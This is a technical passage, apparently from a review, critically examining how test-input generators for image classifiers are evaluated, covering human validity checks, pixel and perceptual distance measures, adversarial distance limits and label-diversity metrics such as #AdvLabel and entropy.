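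They report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, and call this a good match. That figure looks weaker beside the share of images that were valid in the first place. Across all three datasets, the assessors agreed on 914 images and judged 819 of them valid, so a program that accepted every image would have matched them 90% of the time. Adding up the published counts gives this comparison:

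| | Accept everything | SelfOracle | DAIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 90% | 81% | 70% |
| Invalid images rejected, of 95 | 0 | 29 | 40 |
| Valid images rejected, of 819 | 0 | 107 | 216 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and both validators score close to 0. SelfOracle correctly rejected 29 images, all generated by DeepJanus from SVHN, but none of the 65 invalid images from the other tools.

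### Three generative models behind one search

For these reasons, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used 364 human assessors instead of automated validators in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. To test how much the choice of generative model matters, they ran the same genetic search with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. Each model generated 100 images per task, and those the classifier labelled correctly became seeds. The search mutated each seed's latent vector for up to 250 rounds and stopped at the first misclassification, so each seed yielded at most one misclassified image.

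They ran every search with a small and a large initial mutation, the large one ten times the size of the small. With large mutations on MNIST, the results were:

| | Seeds | Misclassified | Valid | True failures | True failures per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 87 | 87 (100%) | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| VAE | 99 | 99 (100%) | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| GAN | 99 | 96 (97%) | 67 | 42 | 42% |

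The GAN has the lowest misclassification rate and the most true failures. Its lead over the VAE could be due to chance, but the diffusion model is far behind both. For the diffusion model, the formula gives 87 × 40.2% × 34.3% = 12, so only about one in seven of its apparent failures is a true failure.

The order changes on photographs. For pizzas from ImageNet, the diffusion model had 73 misclassified images, all of them valid, and 63 true failures. The GAN had more misclassified images (99) but only 44 true failures. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model had 37 true failures, the GAN five and the VAE four. Maryam and colleagues describe the diffusion model's lead over the GAN on CIFAR-10 as up to 32 times, but it had 32 more true failures, or about seven times as many.

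Tuning a generator by its success rate can make it worse. With the larger mutation on SVHN, the diffusion model produced more misclassified images (95, up from 66) but fewer true failures (4, down from 15). On CIFAR-10, however, the same change raised its true failures from 29 to 37. Across all the models, Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations harm validity or label preservation.

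Across the five tasks and both mutation sizes, the classifiers got 1,819 images wrong. The assessors confirmed 1,177 of these as valid and 634, or 35%, as true failures. The search kept latent vectors within the range seen in training, the safeguard SINVAD lacked. The GAN also received the intended class as an input, and the diffusion model received a text prompt naming it. Many labels still changed; with large mutations, the diffusion model made 82 valid images from teddy bears, and people no longer saw a teddy bear in 36 of them.

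The percentages in this study are not directly comparable with those of Riccio and Tonella. Maryam and colleagues divide the number of valid images by all misclassified images, including those on which the assessors disagreed, while Riccio and Tonella leave the disputed images out. Including them lowers SINVAD's validity on SVHN from 90% to 67%.

### How reliable are the human checks?

Both studies asked two people about each image and discarded the images they disagreed on. This removes careless answers, but it also removes images that are hard to read. Suppose 70% of people would read an altered "5" as a "5" and the rest would read it as a "6". Two randomly chosen assessors would both answer "5" 49% of the time (0.7²), both answer "6" 9% of the time (0.3²), and disagree the remaining 42% of the time. A majority vote of three assessors would choose "5" 78% of the time.

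Many generators search for images that fall between two digits, because these easily change a classifier's answer. The stated rule in both studies concerns agreement on whether an image is valid, so it leaves open what happens when both assessors call an image valid but one reads a "5" and the other a "6". Such an image cannot count as a true failure, whether it is excluded or treated as having lost its label.

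Excluding disputed images from the true failures is reasonable. If 30% of people read an image as a "6", a classifier that does the same has not clearly made a mistake. Excluding them from the total as well is harder to defend, because a generator then looks more reliable when it produces more ambiguous images. SINVAD's assessors disagreed on 26 of its 100 SVHN images and 10 of its 20 ImageNet images. If all 26 disputed SVHN images were true failures, SINVAD would have 32 true failures instead of six. Reporting the number of disputed images lets readers work out this range.

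A finer scale can show how ambiguous an image is. In the SINVAD study, Kang and colleagues had about 30 people rate each altered image's resemblance to the two classes from 1 to 5, and the confusion score was

5 − |score for the new class − score for the seed's class|

An image that looks equally like a "7" and a "9" scores 5, and one that is clearly a "7" scores 1. But the score does not measure validity, because an image that resembles neither digit also scores 5.

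The wording of the question also affects what can be learned from the answers. Merabishvili and colleagues showed two assessors an image with its source class and asked whether it was a valid example of that class. A "yes" confirms that the image is valid and has kept its label, which is enough for counting true failures. But assessors would answer "no" to both a clear "6" from another source class and an unreadable scribble, so developers can't tell from that answer what to repair in the generator. Showing people the expected class may also encourage them to see it.

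The human study in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* asked participants to rate each ImageNet image's realism from 1 to 5 and, in a separate question, to say whether the original class was present, with "unsure" as an option. The realism scores below are rescaled to 0–1, and the misclassification rates cover the three classifiers in the study.

| | Misclassification rate | Label preservation | Realism | Unsure |
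|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 82% to 95% | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

As with the escape ratio, HyNeA and GIFTbench differ greatly despite equal misclassification rates, though the figures for GIFTbench are uncertain. GIFTbench supports only two of the ten classes, and each of the survey's two batches contained one image per class, so people judged only four GIFTbench images. The 20 valid respondents also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.34.

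Some tasks need specialists to judge whether an altered image keeps its label. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that inspects photographs of power lines for defects. The company used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs, producing 7,623 altered images. Two trained labellers marked the images that were distorted or contained invented objects, with a kappa of 0.69, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% on which they disagreed. But the labellers could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked under the added snow, so the company's experts checked every image the labellers had passed and rejected those in which a defect had appeared or vanished.

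### Active learning

That much checking is expensive, so Ghobari and colleagues built HiL-TV, which asks people only about the difficult images. It is a form of active learning, where a program uses its own uncertainty to decide which examples need a human label. HiL-TV works as follows:

1. People label a starting sample of altered images as valid or invalid.
2. For each altered image, the program calculates 13 measures of similarity or quality, most of which compare it directly with its original.
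3. It trains a small classifier on these measures and accepts the predictions whose confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.
4. People label a batch of the remaining images, the program retrains, and the cycle repeats until no images are left.

HiL-TV compares an image with its original, which gives it information about label changes that DAIV and SelfOracle lack, provided the human labels reflect such changes. The experts' labels in the power-line dataset do. For the second dataset, people sorted CIFAR-10 images into "car" and "not car" after seeing each for at most 200 milliseconds. An altered image counts as valid if this answer stays the same, even if a cat has turned into a ship, since both are "not car".

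Ghobari and colleagues count the hand-labelled images as correct when they calculate accuracy. Taking those images out shows how well the program does on the rest:

| | Labelled by people | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on the other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 19.5% | 96% | 95% |
| Power lines | 43.0% | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 94% |

The power-line result is impressive because only 54% of those images were valid, so accepting everything would have done badly. The saving is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where 81% were valid, because people had to label almost half the images to reach 96%. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of hand labelling, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy and beat two methods that each put a threshold on a single measure, one of them using the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

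### Object detectors and vision-language models

Generators that start from text can use another model to check for the expected object. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds details to the caption, and an image generator draws the result. An object detector, OWL-ViT, then discards any picture where it detects no dragonfly. Of the remaining pictures, the program keeps the one that is hardest for a classifier.

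To test the detector, Sivakumar and colleagues showed 699 unfiltered images to seven people, one person per image. The detector's decision matched the person's on 521 of them (75%). The detector accepted 79 images in which people did not see the object and rejected 99 in which they did. The paper also reports a figure of 84%, labelled recall in one place and precision in another. If it is precision, about 74% of the images contained the object before filtering and 84% did afterwards. That is a useful improvement, but about one in six accepted images would still lack the object. The final selection could raise the share without the object, because such images are very hard to classify correctly.

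An object can also be present without being the obvious label. Of all the additions, hot-air balloons most often made an image the hardest of its group for all six classifiers used in the selection. Three other classifiers were 11.9 percentage points less accurate on those images than on other versions of the same pictures. If a large balloon hangs over a small dragonfly, "balloon" is a defensible answer, and a detector that only looks for dragonflies will not flag the problem.

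Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can make more detailed checks. The best recent measurements of how well they agree with people come from studies of image generators in general:

- *GenOlympiad* (2026) compared a model's pass-or-fail answers with the majority view of three people, and they matched on 348 of 365 questions (95%). On 117 questions that required supporting evidence, the match was 68% when the model answered directly and 92% when the procedure tied its answer to evidence.
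- *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) found 98% agreement on whether an image showed the right subject, using 100 images.
- *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tested four models on 2,400 judgments labelled by experts. Kappa ranged from 0.47 for the weakest to 0.81 for the strongest.

The best of these judges agree with people far more closely than the autoencoders did, and testers can ask them directly which digit an image shows. But these studies did not select their images for fooling a neural network, as a test-input generator does. When Sivakumar and colleagues also applied their method to vision-language models, accuracy on questions about the pictures fell by about 23%. They also found that image classifiers with different designs and training tend to fail on the same additions. A vision-language judge may therefore make the same mistake as the classifier under test and reject a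 true failure as a changed label. Before relying on such a judge, testers should measure its agreement with people on a sample of the generator's own misclassified images.

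## Distance from the original image

Asking people whether each generated image still fits its original label is slow, so many studies measure how much the image differs from the original and assume that a small difference doesn't change the correct label. That assumption is safer for some kinds of change and some distance measures than for others.

### Pixel distances

Subtracting the original image from the generated image gives a change for each pixel value. The L0 distance is the number of nonzero changes. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the size of the largest change, whether positive or negative. Some benchmarks also use L1, the sum of the sizes of the changes.

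Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and lighten it in two ways:

| | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel lightened by 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All 784 pixels lightened by 0.025 | 784 | 0.7 | 0.025 |

Lightening all 784 pixels of an image by 0.025 gives the same L2 distance as brightening a single pixel by 0.7, because √(784 × 0.025²) = 0.7. A tester with an L∞ limit of 0.03 would accept only the overall lightening, while a tester with an L0 limit of ten pixels would accept only the single-pixel change.

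L2 also grows with the size of the image. Adding 0.025 to every pixel value gives an L2 distance of 1.4 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 13 on a colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels. L2 distances from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

Pixel distances can also be a very poor measure of how different two images look to people. If a white vertical stroke on black, one pixel wide and 20 tall, moves one pixel to the right, 40 pixels switch between black and white. L0 is then 40, L2 is 6.3 and L∞ is 1, the highest possible value, but a person sees the same stroke. Turning four black pixels white to close the loop of a "5" gives an L2 distance of only 2, but the result may be a "6". *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives blur as a well-known example, since blurring an image changes its appearance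 a lot but produces only a small L2 distance.

### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images one small window at a time. For windows *x* and *y* it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is a window's average brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

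SSIM falls only slightly when the lighting changes evenly. If a window has an average brightness of 0.5 and every pixel becomes 0.1 lighter, the variances and the covariance stay the same, and the score drops only to about 0.98. SSIM is less suited to movement, because a shifted image puts different content in each window. Zhang and colleagues point out that its designers did not have geometric distortions in mind.

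Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares the two images inside a neural network that someone has already trained, often to classify photographs. At each layer *l* and position *p*, the network produces a vector of feature values. LPIPS scales each vector to length 1, multiplies every feature by a weight, and takes the squared L2 distance between the two images' vectors. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

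LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ meanₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₚ − ŷₗₚ)‖²

Zero means that the features are identical. To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgments in which people saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and chose the closer one. They scored each distance by how often it agreed with people's choices:

| | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
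| Features of AlexNet, before fitting the weights | 68.9% |
| Other people | 73.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. The network features close about half of the gap between L2 and the people, but still leave many disagreements. *CLPIPS* (2026) cites a study of images regenerated from text prompts in which existing similarity measures agreed only moderately with human rankings. Small image shifts are also a known problem for these measures, and *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes a replacement built to withstand them.

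A more basic problem for test generators is that LPIPS approximates how different two images look, not whether a "5" is still a "5". This is because Zhang and colleagues used patches of 64 by 64 pixels, partly to focus people on low-level similarity rather than the meaning of the picture.

### FID compares two sets

FID has "distance" in its name but does not measure how far an image is from its seed. The network behind it turns each image into 2,048 features, and the score depends only on the mean *m* and covariance matrix *C* of the features in each set, generated and real:

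FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

With a single feature, FID would be the squared difference between the means of the seeds and the outputs, plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. It doesn't compare each output with its own seed. Suppose a faulty generator just shuffles the seeds, so that it returns an "8" for a "3" and returns the "3" for some other digit. The outputs are the same set of images as the seeds, so the FID is exactly 0, even if every image has the wrong label.

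FID also needs many images, because each covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries. A few hundred misclassified images are far too few to estimate them well.

### For and against a distance limit

Vekariya and colleagues set no strict pixel limits, so that their fuzzer can change the weather or lighting. They consider such limits better suited to attacker-style testing. In one of their examples, a classifier reads a house number "6" as a "5" after autocontrast, which stretches the pixel values until the darkest is black and the lightest is white. If the values in a photograph run from 0.3 to 0.7, autocontrast changes the darkest and lightest pixels by 0.3 each. That is nearly ten times 8/255, a common L∞ limit, but the digit may well be easier to read than before.

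This is a good argument against using pixel distance to limit fog, but fog still needs some limit, because thick enough fog hides the digit. Generators that don't minimise the distance from the original tend to produce images further from it. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compares four attacks, three of which minimise this distance. The fourth, the fast gradient sign method, was more likely to produce distant images, some of them meaningless.

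A limit in the units of the change itself, such as degrees of rotation or density of fog, would fit better. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for robust classifiers, takes a similar approach to corrupted images, with a separate score that averages accuracy over corruption types and severity levels.

The case for a distance limit is stronger when the concern is an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with no limit could change what the image shows, which no defence could withstand. A precise limit also makes a claim of robustness testable. They concede that pixel limits match real threats poorly, but a classifier that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. Passing such a test is little evidence that a classifier can handle fog or a sticker on a road sign.

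The right limit depends on the dataset. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Success at every limit

An attack that can change an image by any amount should reach a success rate of 100%, because it can turn the original into a real example of another class. For such attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance between the original images and the misclassified ones. Researchers can also set a distance limit and count every image beyond it as a failure.

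A curve gives more information than either number. For each limit ε it plots

S(ε) = share of seeds with a misclassified image within distance ε

Suppose the invented generators A and B had these per-seed success rates within different L2 limits:

| L2 limit | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 15% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Generator B | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

A would rank above B with a distance limit of 1 but below it with a limit of 2. The curve also shows that A does no better when the limit is raised above 1, so its remaining 70 seeds need a different kind of search.

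A generator that looks for the nearest failure to each seed needs only one run, because sorting the distances gives the whole curve, but one that works within a fixed limit has to run again for each new limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search to find the smallest limit at which each image fails.

Such crossings are common. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under attack at ten L2 limits, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. The ranking also depended on the norm. When they ranked the classifiers by the area under the curve of accuracy against limit, the best one under L∞ came 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

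The same curves can rank generators. The area under the accuracy curve equals the average distance an attack needs, with distances capped at the largest limit on the curve, so a smaller area means a better attack. Scionis and colleagues turn this into a score of up to 100%. An attack scores 100% if, for every image, it matches the shortest distance found by any attack in their pool. On one ImageNet classifier, under L2, AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks, scored 93.7%, and their combination of attacks scored 98.4%. At the usual limit of 3.0, the classifier's accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under their combination.

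The shortest distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the shortest one that exists, so it depends on the search as well as the classifier. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports an attack with a median L2 distance of 1.15 on an MNIST classifier for which an established attack needed 3.24.

Neither the curve nor the area under it shows whether an altered image still belongs to its original class. Carlini and colleagues put the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar digit of another class at less than 9. An image counted as a success at a greater distance may therefore show a different digit.

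### Closeness in a comparison of four generators

Mzoughi and colleagues, who reported the success rates above for DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD, also measured distance in the same study. They scored naturalness with LPIPS, using AlexNet's features, and the size of the change with a pixel-based "perturbation magnitude". The table gives LPIPS first, then the average perturbation, with its standard deviation in brackets.

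| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 0.45; 2.50 (0.64) | 0.23; 4.47 (1.81) | 0.22; 12.26 (4.56) |
| DeepFault | 0.17; 0.13 (0.017) | 0.61; 7.85 (0.51) | 0.44; 5.79 (0.30) |
| AdvGAN | 0.12; 3.83 (0.52) | 0.29; 5.34 (0.72) | 0.30; 1.28 (0.10) |
| SINVAD | 0.29; 9.41 (1.45) | 0.56; 28.75 (4.93) | 0.94; infinite (0.0) |

On MNIST, DeepFault has the second-best LPIPS, 0.17, but it fools the classifier on only 1% of seeds. If that score is an average over all generated images, it comes almost entirely from images the classifier got right. A tool that changed nothing would get a perfect score on such an average, as it would on the escape ratio. Averaging over only the misclassified images would avoid this problem. So would taking the median over all seeds and counting the distance for each unsuccessful seed as infinite, in which case DeepFault's median on MNIST would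 be infinite.

The two measures often rank generators differently. DeepFault's pixel changes on MNIST are about 29 times smaller than AdvGAN's, yet its LPIPS is higher. On ImageNet, DeepHunter's pixel changes are almost ten times as large as AdvGAN's, but its LPIPS is lower, perhaps because brightness and geometric changes alter many pixel values but have little effect on the features LPIPS compares. LPIPS scores on MNIST call for extra caution because the LPIPS weights come from judgments about photographs, so a gap between 0.12 and 0.17 may mean little for handwritten digits.

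The unit of the perturbation figures is unclear. Mzoughi and colleagues call the measure an L2 norm, but their formula averages the changes over all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that average could not exceed 1 for a greyscale digit, yet SINVAD's figure is 9.41. If they run from 0 to 255, 9.41 is a change of about 4% of the pixel range per pixel. If the figure is instead an ordinary L2 norm on the 0 to 1 scale, it is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 34% of the range, and SINVAD's average image is further from its seed than the nearest digit of another class typically is.

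SINVAD's infinite perturbation on ImageNet must be an error, since finite pixel values cannot be infinitely far apart. Its LPIPS of 0.94 is more useful, because a score so far above the others would lead a tester to look at the images and find that they are invalid.

Mzoughi and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that success and naturalness tend to trade off. They reason that fooling a classifier usually takes more aggressive changes. The tool with the highest success rate also has the highest LPIPS on CIFAR-10 (DeepFault), but the lowest on MNIST (AdvGAN). The rank correlation between per-seed success and LPIPS, which should be positive if there is a trade-off, is −0.4 on MNIST, 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet. With only four tools, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance one time in six, and the ImageNet figure includes SINVAD's invalid images.

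Comparing different tools is also a weak way to look for a trade-off between success rate and distance. A better test varies the distance limit for one tool. In the *FARE* experiment, the same attack succeeded more often each time the researchers relaxed its LPIPS limit. AdvGAN's MNIST result is compatible with this, because every tool may have to move further from the original image to succeed more often, even if a better tool does well on both measures.

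LPIPS is a doubtful measure of naturalness because it measures distance from the seed image. If the seed shows a dog, a photograph of a different dog is natural but far from it. Adding faint static to the seed produces an image that is still close to it but looks unlike anything a camera would record. Mzoughi and colleagues themselves describe LPIPS as a proxy and call for more measures of naturalness.

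### Spread is a poor measure of diversity

The same study uses the standard deviation of perturbation sizes to measure diversity, on the assumption that changes of more varied sizes make more varied tests. But the size of a perturbation doesn't show its direction. Suppose a generator brightens every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.05, then by 0.10 and then by 0.15. The L2 distances are 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1.14, although all three images test the same thing. Another generator adds fog to one copy of the image, thickens the strokes of a second and rotates a third, each by just enough to reach an L2 distance of 2.8. These tests have much less in common, but their standard deviation is 0.

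The spread also grows with the size of the changes, since doubling every change doubles the standard deviation. Mzoughi and colleagues name SINVAD the most diverse tool on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it also makes the largest changes. If each standard deviation is divided by its average, SINVAD no longer ranks first, with 0.15 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10 against DeepHunter's 0.26 and 0.40. This ratio still measures only how much the sizes of the changes vary.

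Distances between the generated images are a more direct measure of diversity. In their survey, Guo and colleagues list these distances under diversity and distances to the seed under validity. LPIPS can be used to measure both naturalness, where a low distance to the seed is better, and diversity, where a high distance between two generated images is better. These aims conflict for images from the same seed, because the LPIPS between two of them can be at most twice the sum of their distances to the seed. If each is 0.12 from the seed, they can be at most 0.48 apart.

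## Label diversity

A classifier can misread the same "5" as a "6", an "8" or a "3". Testers can count these wrong labels with almost no effort, because the classifier outputs them, and some papers use the count to measure how varied a generator's failures are. The practice is not yet common. In Guo and colleagues' survey of coverage-guided testing, 36 studies report the number or share of misclassified images, nine report the diversity of the errors, and three report how many seeds the errors came from.

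### Seed-label pairs, class pairs and entropy

"Label diversity" refers to three different quantities. Here, the task has *K* classes, and the test suite is the set of misclassified images that the tester keeps.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, count seed-label pairs and call the result #AdvLabel:

#AdvLabel = number of different pairs (seed, wrong label) in the suite

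Each distinct wrong label counts once per seed. Ten altered versions of one "5" add one to the count if the classifier labels them all "6", and two if it labels some "6" and the rest "8". With *K* classes, each seed has *K* − 1 possible wrong labels, so the maximum is the number of seeds times (*K* − 1). The count also cannot exceed the number of images in the suite.

A count of class pairs ignores which seed an image came from and keeps only the seed's class:

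class pairs = number of different pairs (true class, wrong label) in the suite

A class pair consists of an input's true class and the wrong class the classifier assigns to it, so *K* classes allow at most *K*(*K* − 1) class pairs, or 90 for the ten digits. A hundred different fives misclassified as "6" count as a hundred seed-label pairs but only one class pair.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the classifier's answers spread over the classes. If *p*ₖ is the share of images that get label *k*, then

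normalised entropy = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*

where a label that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. The score is 0 when every image gets the same label and 1 when all *K* labels are equally common. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, call it output impartiality and want generators to aim for it together with defect detection and naturalness. The formula in the survey by Guo and colleagues lacks the minus sign, so anyone who copies it will get scores between −1 and 0. The survey also uses the term "class diversity", but for the labels the test images ought to have, which depend on the choice of seeds and not on the classifier's errors.

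Wang and colleagues report a fourth number, #Category, which counts seeds despite its name:

#Category = number of seeds with at least one image in the suite

If the suite contains every misclassified image, #Category divided by the number of seeds tried is the per-seed success rate, which Vekariya and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both reported in 2026. If the tester discards all of a seed's misclassified images, that seed no longer counts, and #Category falls below the number of seeds that produced misclassified images.

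Each seed in the suite has at least one wrong label and at most *K* − 1, so

#Category ≤ #AdvLabel ≤ (*K* − 1) × #Category

Dividing #AdvLabel by #Category gives the average number of different wrong labels per failing seed.

### Labels in the invented example

For the two invented generators, which each start from ten seeds per digit, the scores are:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
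| #Category, out of 100 | 30 | 80 |
| #AdvLabel, out of 900 | 30 | 120 |
| Class pairs, out of 90 | 3 to 9 | 20 to 90 |
| Normalised entropy | 0 | 1 |
| #Category, true failures only | 27 | 45 |
| #AdvLabel, true failures only | 27 | 45 |
| Normalised entropy, true failures only | 0 | 0.60 to just under 1 |

Generator A produces 300 misclassified images but only 30 distinct pairs of seed and wrong label, because the classifier labels all 300 images "8". Generator B produces 120 misclassified images and 120 distinct pairs, because no two images from the same seed get the same wrong label.

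The example gives only bounds on the number of class pairs. A's 30 failing seeds come from at least three digits, none of them "8", so A has between three and nine class pairs. For B, each wrong label occurs on 12 images. Each digit has only ten seeds, and no seed gets the same wrong label twice, so the images with a given wrong label must come from at least two digits. B therefore has at least 20 class pairs.

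Removing the images that are not true failures reduces B's count of seed-label pairs from four times A's to 1.7 times. Both generators then have exactly one pair per seed, so #AdvLabel provides no information beyond #Category. Where B's entropy falls in its range depends on which of its images remain.

The table calculates entropy over only the misclassified images, but the published formula covers every image in a suite, including any that the classifier gets right. If A's failing seeds are spread evenly over the nine digits other than "8", the classifier answers "8" for 400 of A's 1,000 images and each other digit for about 67, so A's entropy rises from 0 to 0.86 under the published formula. Returning the 100 seeds unaltered would score a perfect 1, because the seeds cover the digits evenly.

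### Wrong labels and defects

Wang and colleagues justify these counts by arguing that repeated failures from one seed may indicate a single defect in the classifier. Ten nearly identical versions of the same "5", all classified as "6", probably do have one cause, so it is sensible to count them once, as #AdvLabel does.

Two different wrong labels can have the same cause. If a classifier handles dark images badly, it might read a slightly darkened "4" as "9" and a much darker one as "1", which #AdvLabel counts as two pairs. Conversely, the classifier might read a tilted "5" as "6" and make the same mistake when the "5" has a thicker lower stroke. These errors count as only one pair, even though they could come from separate defects that each need their own repair.

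Clover, the generator that Wang and colleagues introduce, relies on different seeds having related failures. It works on one seed at a time:

1. It finds the seed's best misclassified image so far. "Best" means that the classifier also gives the wrong label a high probability, on average, for 20 slightly perturbed copies of the image.
2. It looks for other seeds of the same class whose best image has the same wrong label.
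3. It takes the change that fooled the classifier on one of those seeds and adds it to the current image.
4. It takes a few further steps along the gradient and keeps the result if the classifier gets it wrong.

If the same change makes a classifier label fifty different images of a 5 as 6, the fifty failures very likely come from the same weakness. #AdvLabel counts them as fifty, while a class-pair count treats them as one, which seems more accurate. But a class-pair count would also merge the tilted 5 with the thickened 5 if both were misclassified as 6, even if they came from different seeds. With either count, evaluators still need to look at what changed in the images.

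### Clover, ADAPT and RobOT

Wang and colleagues compared Clover with two other generators, ADAPT and RobOT. They gave each tool 18,000 training images as seeds and five hours to run. ADAPT uses a genetic algorithm to choose which neurons to stimulate, and spends ten seconds on each seed (20 on CIFAR-100). RobOT follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, the measure of error used in training, and makes only a few attempts per seed. The researchers picked suites of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 images from each tool's output, and averaged the results over three runs.

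The table lists #AdvLabel and then #Category, both for the largest suite and for everything the tool produced. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small clothing images in ten classes.

| | ADAPT | RobOT | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 6,000 images | 2,359 / 1,281 | 4,003 / 3,517 | 6,000 / 6,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, all images | 4,001 / 1,435 | 9,808 / 6,225 | 23,638 / 17,457 |
| SVHN, 6,000 images | 3,384 / 1,415 | 3,747 / 3,615 | 6,000 / 6,000 |
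| SVHN, all images | 11,220 / 1,607 | 10,358 / 8,461 | 21,777 / 15,975 |
| CIFAR-10, 6,000 images | 2,282 / 1,410 | 3,432 / 3,079 | 6,000 / 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10, all images | 4,304 / 1,538 | 8,313 / 5,702 | 27,407 / 17,169 |
| CIFAR-100, 6,000 images | 1,861 / 672 | 2,551 / 2,104 | 6,000 / 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, all images | 3,130 / 675 | 3,993 / 2,704 | 20,237 / 13,596 |

Averaged over the four suite sizes and four classifiers, Clover's #AdvLabel is 2.03 times ADAPT's and 1.55 times RobOT's. For #Category, the ratios are 3.45 and 1.68.

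Suites need to be the same size for a fair comparison, because adding an image can raise either count but never lower it. On CIFAR-10, RobOT's #AdvLabel is 916 for 1,000 images, 3,432 for 6,000 and 8,313 for its full output of about 46,000. RobOT's full output would score higher than Clover's 6,000 images. Dividing by the number of images doesn't correct for this, because new pairs become rarer as a suite grows. RobOT's #AdvLabel per image falls from 0.92 in the smallest suite to 0.18 in the full output.

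Entropy also depends on suite size. It can rise or fall when a tester adds an image, but small suites tend to look more biased than they are. If ten labels are equally likely, suites of 100 images score about 0.98 on average and suites of 500 score about 0.996. The effect can be much larger with real generators. *NPC* (2022), which proposes coverage criteria based on the paths that decisions take through a network, compared coverage with output impartiality in generated suites. The correlation was positive for every model with 500 images but sometimes negative with 100. The paper attributes this to less biased predictions in the larger suites.

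### How the selection rule sets the score

The comparison is still unfair when the suites are the same size, because Clover also picks images differently. It takes the best image from every seed before it takes a second one from any. On all four classifiers it found failures for more than 13,000 seeds, so a suite of 6,000 images has one image from each of 6,000 seeds. #Category and #AdvLabel must then both be 6,000. Clover's scores equal the suite size at all four sizes, and its published average of 3,250 is the average of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000.

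With one image per seed, #AdvLabel also gives no information about the labels. Suppose the classifier labelled every altered CIFAR-10 image "ship", except the altered images of ships, which it labelled "truck". With equal numbers of seeds from each class, #AdvLabel would still be 6,000, but there would be only ten class pairs and the entropy would be 0.14. Wang and colleagues report neither the number of class pairs nor the entropy, so Clover's scores on the ordinary classifiers show that its failures come from many seeds, but not how varied the wrong labels are.

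The researchers selected images for ADAPT and RobOT with RobOT's own method, which sorts the images by a loss-based score, cuts the list into sections and picks at random from each, regardless of seed. RobOT had found failures for 6,225 seeds on Fashion-MNIST and 8,461 on SVHN, so taking one image per seed would have given it 6,000 on both scores, the same as Clover. On CIFAR-10 it would have reached at least 5,702. RobOT would have stayed far behind only on CIFAR-100, with at most 3,993 seed-label pairs.

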